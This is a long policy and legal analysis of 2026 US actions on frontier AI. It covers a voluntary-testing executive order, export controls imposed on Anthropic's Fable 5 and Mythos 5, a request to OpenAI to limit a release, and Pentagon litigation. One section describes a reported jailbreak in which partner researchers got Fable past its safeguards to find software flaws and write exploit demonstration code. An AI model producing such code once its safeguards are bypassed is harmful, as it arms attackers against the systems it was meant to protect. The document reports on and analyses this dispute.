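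*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. A line-by-line comparison shows no other substantive differences. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) likewise called the two texts nearly identical.

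An earlier draft may have made vetting compulsory. Tom's Hardware mentions such a draft, which was never signed, and this fits the New York Times' report of 4 May and Hassett's comparison with the FDA. A source told Axios that some people had pushed for compulsory testing, and that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). If so, Sacks and Baasch had won on both testing and licensing before 21 May. The administration therefore seriously considered a mandatory review in early May, but the draft that Trump refused to sign made review voluntary.

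Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order, but that Trump had ended up signing practically the same document.

### Section 3, step by step

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer systems. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and distribute patches. He told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Section 3 covers testing and gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA until 1 August 2026 to set it up.

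They first had to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which testers can score different models. A model above a certain level of ability counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, sets this threshold after consulting other officials. It's less clear who decides whether a particular model meets it, though most commentators assume that the director does this too.

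A test of ability avoids the main weakness of Biden's threshold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of that year's Claude models. Biden's threshold would have missed any of those models that were good at hacking, but a well-designed hacking test would have caught them. However, because the new threshold is classified, developers can't work out for themselves whether a model will cross it, as they could with 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders also can't check whether the NSA has set it sensibly or applies it evenly.

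Under the framework, a developer can approach the government while a model is still in development to find out whether the model qualifies.

If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports described this as 30 days before *public* release, including NPR's, which Prairie Public carried as *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government's access could begin on 1 September, before any partner had the model, rather than on 1 November. If the framework had existed in the spring, officials could have had Mythos a month before the first 50 organisations did.

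Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the model for only two days would still be within the framework. Trump did not say what should happen if a developer releases a model to the public without first offering it to the partners.

Companies worried about handing over their most valuable product, so access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider theft. The order leaves the details to the agencies.

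The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model like Mythos a month early can fix its software before its rivals do. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order sets no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was a step in the right direction overall, but he told the Associated Press, in an interview that appeared in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, that giving the NSA director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent". He feared that officials could use it against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic. The White House said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,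 that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

Finally, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence, but another part of the order preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, including export controls. Congress could also create a licensing system, and a President can revoke the clause as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore go a little too far when they read the same clause in the draft as an explicit bar on a licensing regime.

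The order Trump signed sets no procedure for when testing finds a dangerous capability. If testers find that a model can shut down a power grid, they can warn utilities, help with patches through the clearinghouse and ask the developer to delay release. Before the cancelled signing, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft would put off deciding how to handle such findings.

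The choice of agencies also drew criticism. CSIS questioned why the Treasury should run a cybersecurity clearinghouse when most of the government's expertise lay elsewhere, although Bessent's role after Mythos probably explains the choice. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. Görgen objected to the NSA's prominent role, arguing that an intelligence agency works in secret and answers mainly to congressional committees, whereas the FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff.

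### The two orders compared

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) argued that the new framework closely mirrored the requirement that Trump had revoked. The resemblance is weaker than the headline suggests, because Biden's order contained no government review of models:

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 (2023) | Trump's order, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
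| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training (10²³ for biological models), or a very large computing cluster | Hacking ability above a threshold in a classified test |
| Duty | Report on training, security, model weights and red-team results | None; a developer may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Tester | The developer | The government, if the developer agrees |
| Risks covered | Mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that spread themselves or manipulate events | Cyberattacks |
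| Legal authority | Defense Production Act; an emergency powers law for cloud providers | No particular statute, since only agencies have duties |
| Publicity | Public thresholds, confidential reports | Secret threshold; officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Penalty | Up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for wilfully refusing to report | None |

Trump's framework builds more directly on the voluntary agreements that the AI Safety Institute signed in 2024. CSIS expected little practical change because five leading developers already had such agreements with CAISI. The main changes were that the framework brought in the NSA and other security agencies and gave officials a say in who gets a dangerous model first.

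The orders would also cover different models. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations that could break into corporate networks would have fallen below Biden's threshold but should be covered under Trump's order. Biden's order would have covered a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that could coach an amateur through making a virus but was a mediocre hacker, while Trump's should not. The Congressional Research Service saw a broader shift from making AI systems safe towards protecting against attacks. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its own agreements, so the orders differ less in practice than in their text.

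If the outside guess of about 10²⁷ operations is roughly right, Mythos would have met both tests. Under Biden's order, Anthropic would have had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run while planning it, and later report its red team's findings. Under Trump's order, officials could have examined the model themselves, but only if Anthropic had invited them. Such an examination would have provided better evidence than a company's summary.

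That condition is unlikely to trouble developers who already cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the new order an important step. The harder case is a company that trains a model with similar capabilities, has no agreement with CAISI and is in a hurry to release it. Biden's order would have required such a company to report a large enough training run, but under section 3 it can release the model without telling the government anything. Meta, whose chief executive had spoken to Trump before the cancelled signing, was not among the five developers that CSIS listed as having agreements.

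## The export-control letter of June 2026 and its legal basis

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to two models that Anthropic had just released. The order had left export-control powers intact.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong protections against misuse. It offered Mythos, which has fewer protections, only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software.

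At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. In principle, American citizens and permanent residents could keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had in effect recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people.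 The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

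Anthropic said on 12 June that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. On 30 June it added that researchers at Amazon, the partner involved, had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

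If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this result. The government's case is harder to assess because officials offered little evidence in public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

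The government's worry was more reasonable than the Amazon demonstration alone suggests. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, so even a harmless bypass might be a sign that a worse one is possible. Anthropic answered that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and had not found one. It also said that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument.

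### How the controls ended

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June and requested answers by 26 June. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had tested them to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

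On that day, Lutnick eased the restriction by lifting the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of named organisations. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable remained unavailable. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

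Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is unclear why Lutnick's letter was necessary.

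Lutnick removed the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic announced four promises to the government at the same time:

- Before the broad release of any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with its own technical staff to help them.
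- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and share its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

These promises go further than the June order, which asks for no computing power or research teams. Anthropic said some of them reflected existing work with the government. But it made them while it needed the same government to let it resume selling its best product, so they are less clearly voluntary than the agreements of 2024.

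### A request to OpenAI

Before Fable returned, the White House also intervened in the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, this time with a request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office wanted the model to go only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, no American administration had made such a request before a release.

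OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release. On 26 June it began what its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls a limited preview. The preview was for about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems.

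CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

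That is correct as a description of the June order. But ten days later, Representative Ami Bera of California asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer hearing this would reasonably conclude that volunteering was safer. Whether BIS could carry out the threat depends on whether Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was lawful.

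### The two authorities Lutnick cited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, an order to a single company like the one BIS sent Nvidia in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

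One of the two authorities Lutnick cited was a section of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It allows the bureau to require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use". The country concerned must be Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, or one of a few others, such as Iran and North Korea.

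A ban on users in Canada or Britain is an odd use of this section. The government's best argument would be that a ban limited to Russia would achieve little, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Toronto. This argument has some merit, since the section covers such diversion as well as direct sales. But a licence requirement for almost everyone outside the United States, and for millions of people inside it, is hard to describe as a requirement for specific exports.

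The definition of "military-intelligence end use" is another obstacle. The term covers activities such as developing, operating or repairing certain controlled military items in support of a military intelligence service. A service that used Fable to break into a bank might not be doing any of these. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported hacking skills give the finding of risk some factual basis. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

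Section 744.22 also requires BIS to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little chance of getting the licence Lutnick told it to apply for. The trusted partners regained access to Mythos through his exemption from the licence requirement rather than through licences from BIS.

His other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It looks like a better fit, because Congress expressly allowed "interim controls", including informing a company that it needs a licence.

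However, the controls are for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". This identification process must include a period for public notice and comment, according to the text on FindLaw. Liccardo and his colleagues also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process in the same section. Kessler testified in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

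Using an interim control to restrict frontier models without first identifying them as an emerging technology seems to go beyond the text, because the section then places hardly any limit on what the Secretary can restrict. Lutnick could reply that an interim control is pointless if it has to wait for months of comments, which would be a good argument if the government had already identified the models and was still writing the permanent rule.

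Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead set technical criteria for dangerous models and publish a temporary control under a holding category already in the regulations. Every developer would then know the limit, and BIS would have to apply it to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

### Three possible exports

Even if Lutnick chose the right authorities, he could require a licence only for an export, reexport or transfer of an item that the regulations cover. The item doesn't have to be on the government's control list, because section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations. This matters because BIS had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, which had briefly put some model weights on the list.

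**An employee handles the weights.** Suppose a Canadian researcher in Anthropic's San Francisco office opens a file containing Fable's weights. The regulations treat releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best because they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard essay, access to them is probably a release.

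Anthropic could still argue that the deemed-export rule does not cover model weights. The rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run and people can't readily understand, and weights are similar in this respect. Mayer Brown also notes that "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name such an item. Neither argument would help if Anthropic copied the weights to a data centre in Toronto, because that would be an ordinary export of software.

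A control on the weights would not have applied to Fable's customers, because the weights never leave the servers that run the model. It would mainly have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from their work. Rozenshtein observes that some of them might have been best placed to fix the jailbreak.

Suppose a foreign user, a programmer in Vancouver, asks Fable to correct some code. The request goes to a server, where the model runs and returns text. The programmer never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

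BIS has long treated this kind of service as outside export control. It concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed.

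The Harvard essay predicts that the Commerce Department will respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The argument is that if enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access to the model amounts to access to the technology.

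The distillation argument is the government's most interesting, but it doesn't prove enough to support Lutnick's position. The regulations don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. Distillation also requires an enormous number of answers, so it could justify a limit on bulk use but not a ban on the Vancouver programmer's use.

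Congress seems to have thought that existing law had a gap here. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by the regulations, but the bill had not become law by the end of June. A bill is fairly weak evidence of what an older statute means, since legislators sometimes restate a power to remove doubt. Still, this one is consistent with BIS's opinions, and a court would want to know why BIS was now claiming a power it had disclaimed for 17 years.

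**The model gives a dangerous answer.** Suppose Fable writes a working program for breaking into a foreign power company for a user in Moscow. The user clearly receives information in this case, and Rozenshtein argues that the answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already cover, such as software for cyberattacks.

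This theory avoids the difficulty over access, but it doesn't fit Lutnick's letter. He restricted the two models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone make. Most of what Fable produces has nothing to do with hacking, so a total ban would make sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends again on the disputed facts about the jailbreak and on CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards.

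### Is the theory plausible?

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both questioned whether using a model remotely is an export, which Rozenshtein thought was "far from clear". He called the legal framework "facially plausible", whereas the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain", but they disagree less than these phrases suggest. Rozenshtein published on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg printed the letter, so he was judging the authorities that the department had probably used. He was also comparing them with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he considered legally dubious.

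The published letter made the government's position look worse. A general appeal to export law could have rested on several theories, but Lutnick relied on two sections, one about military intelligence in a short list of countries and one that depends on an earlier public process. He could probably have restricted access to the weights. The ban on foreign users, which shut the models down, has the weakest support in the regulations.

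### Software that is already public

The regulations exclude published software and technology, and the Harvard essay describes this exclusion as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. It isn't obvious that Fable qualifies, because publishing normally means making something available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. Anthropic let the public use Fable but kept the weights secret, and it gave Mythos only to selected partners.

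The exception is more useful as a reply to the government's theory that answering a prompt releases the model. If that theory is right, Anthropic had already released Fable to the whole world on 9 June, three days before the letter; otherwise, there was no export to license. Lutnick could still point to the user terms, which restrict what people may do with the service, but he would have to explain how a product can be released to each of its users without being available to the public.

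Like the exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, the exception favours developers that post their weights for anyone to download, even though those models are the hardest to recall.

### Sanctions law and "informational materials"

The Treasury has broader powers over services under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law at issue in the tariff cases. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Could the administration have used IEEPA instead?

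The Harvard essay doubts that IEEPA could provide the letter's legal basis. The Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. The existing emergency order on information technology mainly concerns imports from foreign adversaries, not American exports to everyone. The Treasury's sanctions rules also have no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

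Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the ban, relied on the Berman Amendment in its complaint. But the amendment limits only IEEPA, and Lutnick had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent clause. The argument would have mattered more if the government had switched to IEEPA during the case.

### Licences and free speech

Lutnick's letter also raises the First Amendment problem with prior restraint, which here means requiring permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a licensing system for speech must at least include a quick decision and prompt court review in which the censor must justify the ban.

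The closest precedent on software is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program online, and the export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel decided, two to one, that this was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and the process lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore not binding, though it is still the best guide to how such an argument would go.

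If access to Fable is protected speech, *Freedman* requires safeguards that the letter almost entirely lacked. Lutnick set no criteria for getting a licence and no deadline, and the ban was to last until further notice. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the statute normally used to challenge agencies in court.

It is uncertain whether a model's weights or answers count as speech. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that its decision covered source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, and not all software. Weights do not convey ideas to a human reader. The answers are easier to see as speech, since they are mostly text and Americans have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. The government would argue that it was restricting a tool because of what the tool can do, not because of any opinion it might express,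 and that it never barred Americans from using Fable; Anthropic chose to cut them off.

The last point is rather weak, because the letter took effect immediately and Anthropic had no practical way to separate the two groups. A court would probably still more readily accept a narrow licence requirement for weights, or for working attack code, than one that also stopped people from getting help with an essay.

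### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court. It was negotiating with the officials who could lift the ban, and publicly thanked them for their partnership. Legion sued instead, on 23 June, in the federal district court in Washington.

Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said that Fable was integral to its platform and that it had a contractual right to use it. It argued that the ban went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and asked the judge to set the ban aside.

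Legion had a better claim to sue than most customers because it had lost a service it was already using and its Canadian staff were among the users Lutnick had restricted. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question. The government can therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and if it withdraws the letter within a few weeks, the courts may never decide whether the letter was lawful.

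### The Pentagon's other powers

Anthropic did go to court over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow it "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not caught up with the mass surveillance AI made possible.

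On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile. The court remarked that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

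Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act. Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told defence contractors not to do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon based its designations on two different statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts. The courts disagreed:

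| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, two to one |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, it did not meet the legal definition | Yes; it trains the model and could influence it through updates |
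| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it retaliated against public criticism | No, it was responding to failed contract talks |
| Should Anthropic have been heard first? | Yes, the government showed no urgency | No, national security made the matter urgent |

The courts may disagree about what counts as a supply-chain risk because the two statutes are worded differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit distinguished the statutes and held that the one before it did not require a finding of malice. The wording can't explain the disagreement over speech, because both courts considered the same dispute and drew opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive.

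The California court's account of the motive is more convincing. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its remaining reason was that officials did not trust the company, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. The Pentagon also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a security risk, which would be strange if it suspected the company of planning sabotage.

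The appeals judges did face a real difficulty, because a clean test of the current Claude gives the Pentagon only limited evidence about the next version. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But this is true of every developer's models, so if the ability to change a model is enough to make its maker a risk, Hegseth could designate any AI company he falls out with. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the same hearing.

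The evidence is mixed on whether Lutnick's letter was part of the same campaign. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. But Lutnick lifted the ban after 18 days, and the White House soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too. No court has examined Lutnick's motives. The Pentagon dispute helps explain why many people suspected them, and a public standard that applied to every developer would have reduced the grounds for suspicion.

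The D.C. Circuit's ruling remains in force while Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case, so federal contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. Anthropic filed its request on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

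## The unpublished testing framework and the company accord, August to December 2026

President Trump's June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August 2026 to set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry partners the next day. The official gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

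The White House still had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, and the text has apparently not leaked since. Outsiders know about it only from officials' remarks, reporters' sources and a lawsuit.

### Which models and which companies

The framework seems to be short. The government had to list the records it was withholding in the lawsuit, and one is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). That leaves little room for confidentiality terms, a review procedure and rules for choosing trusted partners, although the classified benchmarks are presumably in a separate document.

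People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost AI software, Semafor noted. Trump's order defined covered models by their hacking ability, so Politico's sources may only have meant that today's cheaper models fall below the threshold. In that case, the exemption will cover fewer models as cheaper ones improve, unless the NSA keeps raising the threshold. An exemption based on price itself would be strange, since a developer's budget model this year may be better at hacking than its flagship was last year.

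Limiting the programme to US developers is easier to understand, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to lend an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. But it leaves American officials able to test Chinese models only after their release, and Sacks predicted in the spring that those models would soon have advanced hacking skills.

No reliable report describes how the framework treats open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Leaving out open-source developers is odd, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models.

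The list of participants is also secret. CBS News reported that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review. Neither the companies nor the officials have to disclose the participants or the test results.

In late August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Access to all models would go well beyond the June order, which invites developers to share only models above the classified threshold. The NSA has a practical reason to want more, because it can't know which models are above the threshold until someone has tested them. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it would have its own uses for the models.

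### The fight over publication

On 8 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. According to Stan, they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. OpenAI can call the officials who wrote them, but a start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't plan a release around a possible review.

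Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to force publication by requesting the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and suing in early September to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The defendants were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In its complaint, the group called the framework part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

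The White House argued that some of the tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that even if material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Freedom of Information Act, however, gives the public a right to unclassified records unless a specific exemption applies.

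The government's initial response was quick and nearly useless. By mid-September the science office had released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the fact that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, were involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things:

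- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, apparently the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered in June
- the documents that identify the trusted partners
- the records that identify the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office answered for all four defendants that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

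The government cited three exemptions to withhold the seven-page framework. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged government documents, such as drafts and legal advice. Exemption 5 looks like the weakest, because courts generally don't let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted and is applying. Officials had also already previewed this policy to outside companies.

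The claim that the document is classified is harder to judge. If it is, the executives at the August briefing either held security clearances or saw an unclassified version, which could presumably go to Protect Democracy too. A judge can settle this by reading the seven pages in private.

Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", but she did not cite an example of either. Her stronger argument is that officials will make mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

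### Is the programme voluntary?

The testing framework is legally voluntary. Trump's order authorises no licence or permit, and no statute lets the NSA demand a model or fine a developer for withholding one.

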